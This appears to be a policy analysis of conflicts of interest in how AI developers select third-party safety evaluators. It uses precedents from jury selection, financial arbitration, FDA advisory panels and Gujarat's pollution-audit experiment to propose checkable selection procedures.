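Section 2.2 of AEF-1 prohibits the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't prohibit the developer's rivals from doing so. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaching that section. The evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's equity but could still carry out the evaluation.

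When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they count a panellist's tie to any company whose product competes with the one under discussion as a conflict of interest. A panellist with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is a real example. Anthropic invested in its $50 million funding round in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. The public announcements establish both facts, but not whether Anthropic still holds its shares or has any control over Goodfire. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, was also a major investor in Anthropic, so a search for Anthropic's name alone would have missed part of the connection.

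If Anthropic's stake in Goodfire has any effect, it is more likely to make Goodfire harsh than lenient towards OpenAI, because Anthropic benefits when its rival looks careless. The stake is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was seeking a favorable opinion. However, OpenAI could use it to dismiss a critical report, and Anthropic might have rights as an investor to information about Goodfire's work.

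Goodfire could settle most of this with a short statement disclosing the size of Anthropic's stake, any board seat or information rights that come with it, and any contracts between the two companies. If the stake is small and carries no special rights, disclosure should be enough. If it is large, one compromise, based on the medical rule, would be for Goodfire to run its tests and another assessor to decide what the results mean for OpenAI's safety.

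The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), asks for more than AEF-1. It calls for embedded evaluators that frontier AI companies do not own or govern, which would exclude control by a competitor. It leaves open whether a small stake counts as ownership.

### Family, future access and donors

AEF-1's specific rules on family appear to cover shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant but not by a sibling. Friends are harder still to include, because friendship is difficult to define precisely enough for a form. METR has also gone beyond the checklist here by declaring that some staff had close personal relationships with company employees. A workable question would cover anyone whose job or wealth could plausibly affect the evaluator's judgement, and give examples such as siblings, housemates and former partners.

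Bak-Coleman's next objection concerns the hope of being invited back, which no declaration can remove. SecureBio's position at Anthropic shows how this pressure can arise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where it needs approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

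It is reasonable to start with limited access and extend it as trust grows, but SecureBio writes its review knowing that the company under review will decide whether to extend its access. The need for Anthropic's approval also seems to conflict with SecureBio's own rule that developers can't remove unfavourable findings. The two are compatible only if Anthropic uses its approval solely to protect confidential information, so an investigator should ask both organisations whether the contract restricts it to that purpose.

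Outsiders can measure part of this dependence by counting repeat engagements. METR's list of updates and its November assessment show at least eight published pieces of work on Anthropic between late October 2025 and early November 2026. An arbitrator would have to disclose a second appointment by the same party within three years. The count shows how much of METR's research relies on one company's cooperation, but it doesn't suggest that METR has become lenient, since its work is public and much of it is critical.

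Bak-Coleman's last objection is that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier companies does not mention investors. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter, and the fund's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Anyone who searched only for payments from Anthropic to METR would miss this connection.

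How much such a tie matters is debatable. The donor gains if Anthropic's shares rise, but people who pay for research into the dangers of AI seldom want reassuring answers. METR has many other supporters, including government bodies and large foundations with broad interests. A donor who provides 2% of an evaluator's income has little power over it, whatever shares they own. A donor who provides 60% could force it to close by withdrawing the money. Evaluators should therefore publish each large donor's share of their income and ask those donors about their holdings. A fund that all the developers pay into, which Tech Policy Press proposes, would reduce the need for donors but would make every evaluator depend on the industry as a whole.

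The questions in the table would close most of these gaps.

| Tie | Specific coverage in AEF-1 | A better question |
|---|---|---|
| Past work | Current jobs only | Has the developer or a competitor paid anyone on the team in the past four years? |
| Future work | None | Has anyone on the team discussed a job with either since the evaluation was first proposed? |
| Competitors' stakes | Disclosure of equity | How large is the stake, and does it carry votes, a board seat or rights to information? |
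| Family and friends | Apparently only the shares of a spouse, partner or dependant | Could the job or wealth of anyone close to a team member affect that person's judgement? |
| Future access | None | What has the developer said about further work or wider access? |
| Donors | None | Which donors provide more than 5% of income, and do they own shares in AI companies? |

After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the forum referred him to AEF-1 as evidence of its members' independence, which led him to write the second. The forum's September letter was more modest, describing AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and stating that "far more work will be necessary". Bak-Coleman is right about most of the gaps, and new questions would be easy to add. His broader conclusion, that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent, goes further than his examples. They show ties that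 the checklist missed, at least one of which the evaluator disclosed anyway, but they don't show that anyone softened a finding.

### Whether a shared outlook counts as bias

Two people can have no financial or personal connection and still agree about everything that matters to an evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues worry about a "monoculture" of this kind, and Bak-Coleman traces part of it to money. He writes that many of the forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has spent heavily on preventing AI disasters. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organisations he examined, had advised OpenAI on policy and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

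Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were groups with green-sounding names whose money came from oil investors. The comparison is fair as a point about appearances, but it is a weaker guide to what the evaluators will find. An oil investor who wanted to mislead the public would fund people who doubted the danger, while effective altruist donors have mostly funded people who think AI could be catastrophic.

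A belief about AI risk is not a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, since the believer gains nothing from a particular finding. Excluding everyone who holds such a belief would also exclude the people who know the subject, because anyone who has studied it for years has reached some conclusions. A shared outlook becomes hidden selection bias when the developer prefers people who hold it, doesn't disclose the preference, and so makes a particular result more likely.

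The direction of that bias depends on the question. Evaluators who fear losing control of AI will probably look hard for signs of deception and judge them severely, but they may give little thought to whether a model discriminates against job applicants or harms lonely teenagers. A developer that appoints only these evaluators could face tough scrutiny of distant dangers and almost none of everyday ones, even though every report would be honest. An outsider looking for this kind of bias learns more from the list of risks that nobody tested than from the verdicts.

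One answer is to balance the team, with as many sceptics as pessimists. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues against treating balance as an end in itself. The company, which recruits experts to judge AI systems, thinks a "perfectly balanced nose count" can get in the way of finding independent thinkers who understand views they don't share. It also uses no anonymous raters. It expects its experts to resist pressure because they could lose public reputations they have spent decades building.

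A panel of three zealots from each side could be balanced but useless, because none of them would be open-minded. But open-mindedness is difficult for an outsider to verify. Reputation discourages an expert from selling a verdict, but someone famous for a particular view of AI may find it embarrassing to report evidence against that view. The most reliable advantage of naming the experts is that outsiders can look up what they have said.

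An investigator can collect each reviewer's public statements from before the appointment and sort them by how closely they bear on the question being evaluated. As with arbitrators, general essays should count for far less than statements about the particular model or developer. Someone who doesn't know the reviewers' verdicts should do the sorting, since it is easy to read leniency into an old article when you know how its author later voted.

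Evaluators could make bias easier to check for by writing down, before testing begins, how likely they think each possible finding is and what evidence would change their minds. If all six members of a team put the chance of a serious problem below 5%, readers would know that the team started out optimistic and could give more weight to a warning from it than to a clearance. The developer should state which viewpoints it looked for and whether it approached anyone known to disagree with it.

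## Testing a panel's make-up and verdicts for signs of biased selection

One panel member with a tie to the developer is weak evidence of biased selection, because innocent ties are common in this field. The number of tied members can be more informative, since anyone who knows the candidate pool can calculate how many a neutral selection would usually include. Outsiders can also test verdicts by checking whether the chosen evaluators are more lenient than other candidates would have been.

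### Counting the tied members

Suppose a developer appoints a panel of five from 40 qualified candidates, 10 of whom have a financial tie to it. If the developer ignores ties, every possible group of five is equally likely. The chance of getting exactly *k* tied members is then given by the hypergeometric formula:

P(*k*) = C(*K*, *k*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here *N* is the size of the pool, *K* the number of tied candidates in it and *n* the size of the panel. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Of the 658,008 possible panels, 6,300 have exactly four tied members and 252 have five. Under neutral selection, the chance of four or more tied members is therefore 6,552 in 658,008, or about 1%. The chance of three or more is about 9%, and the chance of at least one is 78%.

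Now suppose the developer replies that only 20 of the 40 candidates met its security requirements, including all 10 of the tied candidates. A neutral choice from those 20 would produce four or more tied members 15% of the time, so the same panel now looks fairly ordinary instead of very unusual.

The critic should then ask how the developer cut the pool from 40 candidates to 20. If the developer had chosen the 20 at random, all 10 candidates with ties to the developer would have remained about once in 4,600 attempts. There may be an innocent explanation, because organisations that have worked for a developer have usually passed its security checks already, but the critic now knows which step needs explaining. American courts have examined the stages of jury selection in the same way. In *Alexander v. Louisiana* (1972), Black people made up 21% of the community, one of the 20 people called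 for grand jury service and none of the 12 who served.

Critics can also define the pool in a way that favours their case. A pool of every organisation with relevant expertise will be much larger than one of organisations that have already tested advanced models. Kenya's AI safety institute would be in the first but perhaps not the second. According to Adan and colleagues, its researchers built new tasks on fraud and impersonation for an international testing exercise in 2025, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. Both sides should agree on the pool before anyone counts the ties, or the critic should publish the result for each reasonable definition.

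A panel can be chosen neutrally without being chosen at random. For example, if it needs two biologists and three security specialists, and most security specialists have worked for developers, the critic should do the calculation separately for each specialty.

### How much bias a small panel can hide

The make-up test rarely raises a false alarm, but it also misses most bias. Suppose that at each pick, the developer is three times as likely to choose any given tied candidate as any given untied one. In the pool of 40, the 10 tied candidates then have the same combined chance of supplying the first pick as the other 30. Even with this bias, the panel would have four or more tied members only about 14% of the time. The test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a bias that really exists, is therefore very low.

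| Pool and panel | Warning sign | Chance if the choice is neutral | Chance if the developer favours tied candidates three to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 candidates, 10 tied, panel of 5 | 3 or more tied | 9% | 46% |
| 40 candidates, 10 tied, panel of 5 | 4 or more tied | 1% | 14% |
| 20 candidates, 10 tied, panel of 5 | 4 or more tied | 15% | 58% |
| Five separate panels of 5, each from the pool of 40 | 12 or more of the 25 seats tied | 0.7% | About 60% |

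A suspicious result should therefore change people's minds much more than a reassuring one. Someone who initially thinks this kind of bias is 20% likely should raise that estimate to 78% after seeing four or more tied members in a panel from the pool of 40, but lower it only to 18% after seeing three or fewer. A developer that cites a panel with three or fewer tied members as proof of its fairness is claiming far too much.

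The test is even weaker when the complaint is that a developer keeps out its critics. If only two of the 40 candidates are known to be strict, a panel of five chosen without bias will leave both out 76% of the time. Both would have to be left off 11 such panels in a row before the probability of this happening by chance fell to about 5%.

The last row of the table shows why it helps to combine several panels. A critic can add up the tied members appointed across several years, or across a developer's cyber, biology and deployment panels, and compare the total with what neutral choices would produce. Because candidate pools may differ, the critic should calculate the expected number separately for each panel before adding them up. Only real decisions should count, so five people appointed for five-year terms are one set of choices, not a new set each year.

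Testing many kinds of tie creates the opposite problem. Suppose a critic runs separate tests for shares, past jobs, grants, shared funders and six other ties, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, a neutral panel has a 40% chance of setting off at least one. The usual correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.5%. But four tied members out of five would then no longer count as suspicious, and the biased developer would produce five out of five less than 2% of the time. It is better to name one or two kinds of tie in advance, test those, and treat any others as leads to investigate.

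### The jury precedent

The best-known legal use of this reasoning is *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered how Hidalgo County, Texas, chose its grand juries. Jury commissioners picked the candidates largely at their own discretion. Rodrigo Partida, whom a grand jury had indicted for burglary, showed that Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 39% of the people summoned over 11 years (339 of 870).

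The Court compared that number with what a random draw would produce. The expected number was 870 × 0.791, or about 688. The standard deviation, which measures how far random draws typically stray from the expected number, was

√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12.

The shortfall of 349 was therefore about 29 standard deviations. The Court said that "for such large samples", a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. Chance alone produces a gap of two or more about 5% of the time, and of three or more about 0.3%.

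The Court stated its rule "for such large samples", and the rule can mislead when applied to a small panel. In the panel of five from a pool of 40, the expected number of tied members is 1.25, and the Court's formula gives a standard deviation of 0.97. Four tied members is 2.8 standard deviations above the expected number, which in a large sample would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. The hypergeometric formula, which is the right tool for small panels, gives 1%, so the Court's formula understates the probability by a factor of about four. *Statistical Testing of Peremptory Challenge Data for Possible Discrimination* (Gastwirth, 2016) deals with a similar problem in court, where lawyers remove jurors from a single small group.

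Even samples of a few hundred can be inconclusive. In *Boykins v. Maggio* (1983), a federal appeals court expected 27 Black people among 192 jurors and found 17. That was more than a third below the expected number, but only two standard deviations below it. Some courts instead use the gap in percentage points, but *Representative Cross Section* (2026), a law review note, argues that this measure fails to protect small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the pool, excluding it completely produces a gap of only five points. The note recommends also using standard deviations and the gap as a percentage of the group's share of the pool, which would be 100% in this example.

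The definition of the pool was also disputed in *Castaneda*. Texas suggested that differences in education explained the shortfall. Among adults over 25 with some schooling, Mexican-Americans made up 65%, not 79%. Using the lower figure, the Court calculated that the chance of such a shortfall was still less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. The choice of pool hardly mattered with 870 people and so large a gap, but it could change the result for an AI panel of five.

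Courts have also had to decide which years to combine. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a defendant wanted to focus on 1977, the only year in which that year's three commissioners had all served together. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused because *Castaneda* requires evidence over a significant period. But the defendant had a point. If a new safety chief starts choosing the evaluators, five years of neutral appointments by a predecessor can hide the change. In *Castaneda*, the Supreme Court had avoided this problem by also examining the two and a half years under the judge who appointed the commissioners in Partida's case. Outsiders should likewise report both the total and the figures for each selecting party.

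Partida won five to four. His figures, together with a procedure that left much to the commissioners' discretion, shifted the burden to Texas. The state never called the commissioners to explain their choices, and the majority added that a simple denial from them would not have been enough.

Justice Powell, dissenting, accepted that the shortfall "did not occur by chance" but denied that this proved deliberate discrimination. Three of the five commissioners were themselves Mexican-American. The federal trial judge had suggested instead that the commissioners came from the higher social classes and tended to choose people like themselves. AI developers could easily produce the same pattern by appointing people their staff already know. A statistically significant result therefore shows only that the pattern needs an explanation.

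### Comparing verdicts

A panel's make-up is only indirect evidence of bias, because people with ties may be strict and people without them may be lenient. Verdicts are more direct evidence. The most direct test is to have a chosen evaluator and an outside one assess the same models. Suppose they both assess 12 models and agree about six. Only the other six can show which evaluator is more lenient. If they are equally lenient, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the chosen evaluator will be the more lenient one in all six cases 1.6% of the time. It will be the more lenient one in at least five cases 11% of the time, so that result wouldn't prove much.

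Unequal access can distort a comparison between the chosen evaluator's verdict and an outsider's. An outsider who can use only the public product may miss a flaw that the chosen evaluator could see from inside the company, and would then wrongly appear more lenient.

If the evaluators have assessed different models, the test needs far more data. A researcher would need about 80 verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance threshold, that one group clears 80% of models and another clears 60%. Detailed scores contain more information than a pass or a fail, so the test is much easier when evaluators publish them.

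Outsiders can also compare an evaluator's findings before and after the developer renews its contract. Suppose it reported serious problems in four of the eight models it tested before the renewal and in one of the eight it tested afterwards. This drop could be due to chance. If 16 models, five of them with serious problems, are split at random into two groups of eight, the first group will contain at least four of the five 14% of the time. The models may also have become safer. To account for that, outsiders can look at evaluators that had no contract up for renewal over the same period. If their findings became milder too, the renewal is probably not the cause.

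The third test examines which evaluators are not invited back. Suppose five of a developer's ten evaluators published critical reports last year and five published favourable ones, and the developer then drops four, all of them critics. If the verdicts made no difference, the chance of this would be 2.4% by the same hypergeometric formula, and the chance that at least three of the four would be critics would be 26%. Nobody has to guess how strict an evaluator is, because its last report is public. Whoever runs the test does need to ask the four whether they wanted to return, since an evaluator that leaves for better-paid work has not been punished for its findings.

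### How firms choose arbitrators

The clearest evidence that an informed party can bias a selection comes from the arbitration of disputes between American investors and their financial advisers. FINRA, which regulates brokers, sends both sides a randomly generated list of candidates. Each side strikes out some names and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined rank gets the case. Arbitrators earn nothing from FINRA unless the parties choose them.

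Egan, Matvos and Seru studied about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019 in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2025). They estimated how generous each arbitrator was to customers, controlling for the type of complaint, the size of the claim, the adviser's record, the place and the year. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of what the customer had asked for, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

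For 536 cases, they could also compare the arbitrators who were chosen with everyone on the random list. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were roughly 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. Since the list was random, FINRA could not have caused this by offering the parties mostly industry-friendly names.

The most likely explanation is that firms know more about the arbitrators than customers do. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike, while most customers have little experience of arbitration. Customers who hired lawyers specialising in these disputes got arbitrators whose typical awards were about eight percentage points higher than those of the arbitrators that customers without a lawyer got. In 2007 FINRA limited each side to four strikes per list, and the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

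Much of an apparent difference between arbitrators can be luck, which matters to any outsider who wants to repeat this study on AI evaluators. The details of the cases explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrators' identities raised this to 55%. But when the researchers assigned arbitrators to cases at random, so that identity could not matter, the figure still rose to 37%. With only a few cases for each arbitrator, some will look harsh or generous by chance, so the researchers scaled down their estimates. A ranking of AI evaluators based on three reports each would also mostly reflect luck.

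Even a very large study of this kind can miss part of the bias. Comparing arbitrators with one another shows who is friendlier to the industry than the rest, but not whether all of them have become too friendly in the hope of being picked. Egan and colleagues used an economic model to estimate this second effect. They calculated that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of the difference came from firms' skill at striking names, and 40% from arbitrators competing to please firms. The 40% figure is less certain because it depends on the model's estimate of what arbitrators would have awarded without this competition.

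Earlier studies of disputes between unions and employers found that arbitrators were nearly interchangeable. Both sides knew the arbitrators well, so anyone who favoured one side risked being struck out by the other. The selection of AI evaluators is more open to bias than the selection of arbitrators in investor disputes, because the developer normally chooses alone and nobody can strike out its favourites. If all the evaluators have softened their findings to win work, comparing those the developer chose with those it rejected will show no difference.

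### Ties and votes on drug panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on new drugs, and publishes transcripts that record the members' votes and declared ties. These panels provide the best available test of whether ties predict verdicts, and therefore whether ties are worth counting.

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 FDA advisory committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. The lead author worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure rules. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific product. The person who recorded the votes could not see who had declared a conflict.

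The researchers compared members with and without ties at the same meeting and then combined the results, so that votes on a good drug were never compared with votes on a bad one. They had to leave out unanimous votes, which cannot show a difference between members, so only 23 meetings remained. Members with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one, and the data were consistent with an effect between 3% and 17% (the 95% confidence interval). Excluding everyone with a tie would not have changed the outcome of any vote.

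Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, against that competitor's apparent interest. Members with ties to the drug's own maker seemed less likely to vote for it, but only 11 meetings allowed that comparison. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 61% less likely to 39% more likely, so the data could not rule out a substantial bias in either direction.

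Lurie and colleagues suggested that any tie to the industry might indicate a generally favourable attitude towards it. They also thought the FDA might have screened out people with the most serious ties to the drug's maker. The FDA replied that members were voting against their financial interests, which counted against the charge of bias. Outsiders still have trouble judging the screening. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called for more openness about how the FDA decides what counts as a conflict.

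The FDA then paid a consultancy to repeat the study with more data. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covered 172 votes. The combined effect of any tie shrank to 7% and that of a competitor tie to 13%, and neither was statistically significant any longer. A second method, which simulated votes as if ties made no difference, still found that members tied to competitors voted for the product unusually often. This time, leaving out members with ties would have changed seven of 139 outcomes. Six of these changes would have created or broken an even split, and the seventh, on a nasal flu vaccine for young children, would have turned an approval into a rejection.

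A much larger study helps explain the weak results. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) used 15,739 votes from 379 meetings over 15 years and separated members tied only to the drug's maker from those also tied to its competitors. Compared with members who had no ties, the odds of voting for the maker were about 1.5 times as high for members tied only to the maker, and about five times as high for those who sat on advisory boards solely for the maker. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the maker, those odds would mean chances of about 60% and 83%. Members tied to both the maker and its competitors showed no significant bias. Grouping all ties together can therefore hide a strong effect in a small group, so a test of AI panels should separate people who depend on one developer from those who work for several.

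Changing the definition of a conflict of interest can reverse the result. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition. Under a broader one, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. They also found that a law that kept most conflicted members off the panels sharply reduced the average member's expertise and, unexpectedly, led to more votes for approval. A developer or regulator that removes every expert with ties therefore cannot assume that the remaining panel will be stricter.

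*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties are linked to their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. The FDA selects and screens panel members, but speakers volunteer, and drug companies have paid for some of them to travel to the meetings. New evidence will come slowly, because the FDA held only seven panel meetings in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, according to *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

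All these studies of members' votes depend on knowing which members have ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, searched for links that the FDA's disclosure rules largely do not cover. At 38% of 234 meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped to fund. At 11%, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review. Many of these links were not disclosed at the meetings.

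Undisclosed ties make bias harder to detect because members who have them are counted as having none. Suppose members with ties vote yes 70% of the time and members without ties 50%. If a third of the members listed as having no ties actually have one, that group will vote yes about 57% of the time, and the gap will appear to be 13 points instead of 20.

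## Selection procedures that outsiders can check

Statistical tests rarely settle whether a developer biased its choice of evaluators, because panels are small and many ties stay hidden. It can be easier to check how much freedom the selection procedure left the developer. If a computer drew the evaluator's name from a public list, the preferences of the developer's managers matter much less.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade, followed by a second team in the same reporting line and then a separate organisation that the company pays, which is how most outside audits of algorithms work. The top grade goes to an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. But a regulator that picks evaluators in private could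 still favour its friends, and outsiders would be no better able to detect this than if the company had made the choice.

| Design | Who chooses | Who pays | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice with disclosure | Developer | Usually the developer | Whatever the developer publishes, but not its motive |
| Approved list | Developer, from evaluators licensed by a public body | Developer | Whether the evaluator has a licence and meets the published criteria |
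| Rotation | Developer, within a time limit | Developer | Whether the evaluator changed on time |
| Assignment by a regulator or fund | Regulator or fund | Companies, through fees or a pooled fund | Whether the body followed its own rules, if it publishes its reasons |
| Lottery | Nobody, once the list is fixed | Preferably a central fund | The whole draw, but not whether the list was fair |
| Choice by an insurer | Insurer | Insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | How much the insurer would lose in a disaster |

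### Developers that choose within limits

Contracts between developers and evaluators can create a conflict of interest, as the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Disclosure is the cheapest design, but it leaves those contracts in place. It lets a developer pick the evaluator best suited to a particular model, though the developer's motive for choosing that evaluator may stay hidden.

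An approved list keeps out incompetent evaluators and those with the worst conflicts of interest, but the developer can still pick the most lenient one left. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that auditors in such a market would compete on speed and cost. The threat of punishment may not stop them, because penalties can be small and arrive years later. Scholl's example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, whose accountants were fined just $745,000. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few, and a regulator of AI evaluators could face the same problem.

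Supporters of licensing accept part of this argument. The nonprofit Fathom says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than the compulsory kind. This concession matters because a legal duty to be verified creates buyers who only want a certificate.

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can depend on one client, and anyone can check from published names and dates that it took place. An evaluator in its final year has less to lose by being strict. But the developer still chooses the successor, so every other evaluator has a reason to seem accommodating. If only three organisations can test a model's biological abilities, the one that leaves this year may also expect to return soon.

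### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies can't choose their auditors comes from a study in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit since 1996, and the plants in the study chose and paid private firms to do it. Plants reported paying about $480 on average for an audit that should have cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. This happened even though a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

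Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution board to test a different system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules. Each of these plants was audited by a randomly chosen firm, and a central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, whatever they found. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

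Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. These back-checks showed that the old system was largely corrupt. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, though auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

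About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The pollution board mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. More accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

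Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant assigned to it by the draw than at a plant that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. AI has few evaluators to choose from, and this result suggests that better incentives could make the existing ones stricter.

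Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the random draw, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a fixed fee would not have stopped them from shopping for a lenient one. Back-checks alone would have been weak, because auditors known for leniency would still have won customers. With a draw but no back-checks, a plant could have bribed whichever auditor it got. Some separate evidence supports the bonus, since the pollution reported at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But that is a comparison over time, not part of the randomised experiment.

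Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the pollution board's leaders approved the changes in 2012, and random assignment and fixed fees began in 2015, after a court agreed. As of 2019, officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves, and nobody was repeating readings at the plants, so the state was using a system that the experiment had not tested. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but changed nothing.

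The results may not carry over fully to AI. A second engineer can sample the same chimney with the same instruments ten days later, but AI evaluators often design their own tests and judge what the results mean. A back-check would require a frozen copy of the model, the original test materials and agreement on how close the two results should be. There is no guarantee that a lottery without such checks would cut false findings by 80%. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

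The extra costs came to about $1,300 per plant, against estimated benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution, though the researchers call these figures tentative.

### Regulators and funds that choose

A regulator can choose the reviewer even if the company pays for the review. Kalkar and colleagues point out that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an expert review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself. The firm pays even when the regulator makes the appointment.

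One proposal for AI is a compulsory fund that frontier developers would pay into, with other companies joining later. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would help to govern it. Licensed evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. Bids would have to meet requirements for method, expertise, staffing and security before competing on cost. A committee would oversee the assignments, and its members would serve fixed terms and step aside when they had a conflict of interest. The developer could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. The fund would also keep a protected reserve to pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

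The main objection is that this moves the discretion from the developer to the committee. Judging technical plans requires experts, and most of them would come from the same small circle that Kalkar and colleagues fear has become a monoculture. A committee that preferred familiar methods could keep appointing like-minded evaluators even if its members had no financial conflicts of interest. Someone also has to appoint the committee, and that choice would need checking. Publishing the scores would help, and so would drawing lots among all the plans that passed. The design also depends on bodies that mostly don't exist yet, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge.

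In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a fund that could start sooner. Companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each of the top companies would contribute $10 million to $50 million. That is similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after they had worked with one company for a set period.

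Because no new law would back the fund, a company that disliked its assessors could stop contributing or give them poor access. The fund might therefore hesitate to appoint anyone likely to drive a large contributor away. If companies committed their contributions several years in advance, that pressure would be lower. A contract guaranteeing access to whichever assessor the fund picks would reduce it further, but companies would have to agree to it.

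### Insurers that bear the loss

An essay published by both AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) favors compulsory liability insurance over letting developers hire their own verifiers. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would have good reason to want a demanding evaluator, and outsiders who could see how much money it stood to lose would not need to know its private motives.

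Insurance could be useful where a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Such a company has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond the value of its assets. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts this problem, known as judgment-proofness, among the market distortions that determine whether insurance reduces harm. Such a company also has little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily, which is an argument for making insurance compulsory.

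But the insurer's loss is limited too. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, the policy pays at most $1 billion, and a stricter evaluation would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The stricter evaluation would save the insurer $5 million a year on average and everyone else $495 million, so the insurer would refuse to spend more than $5 million on it.

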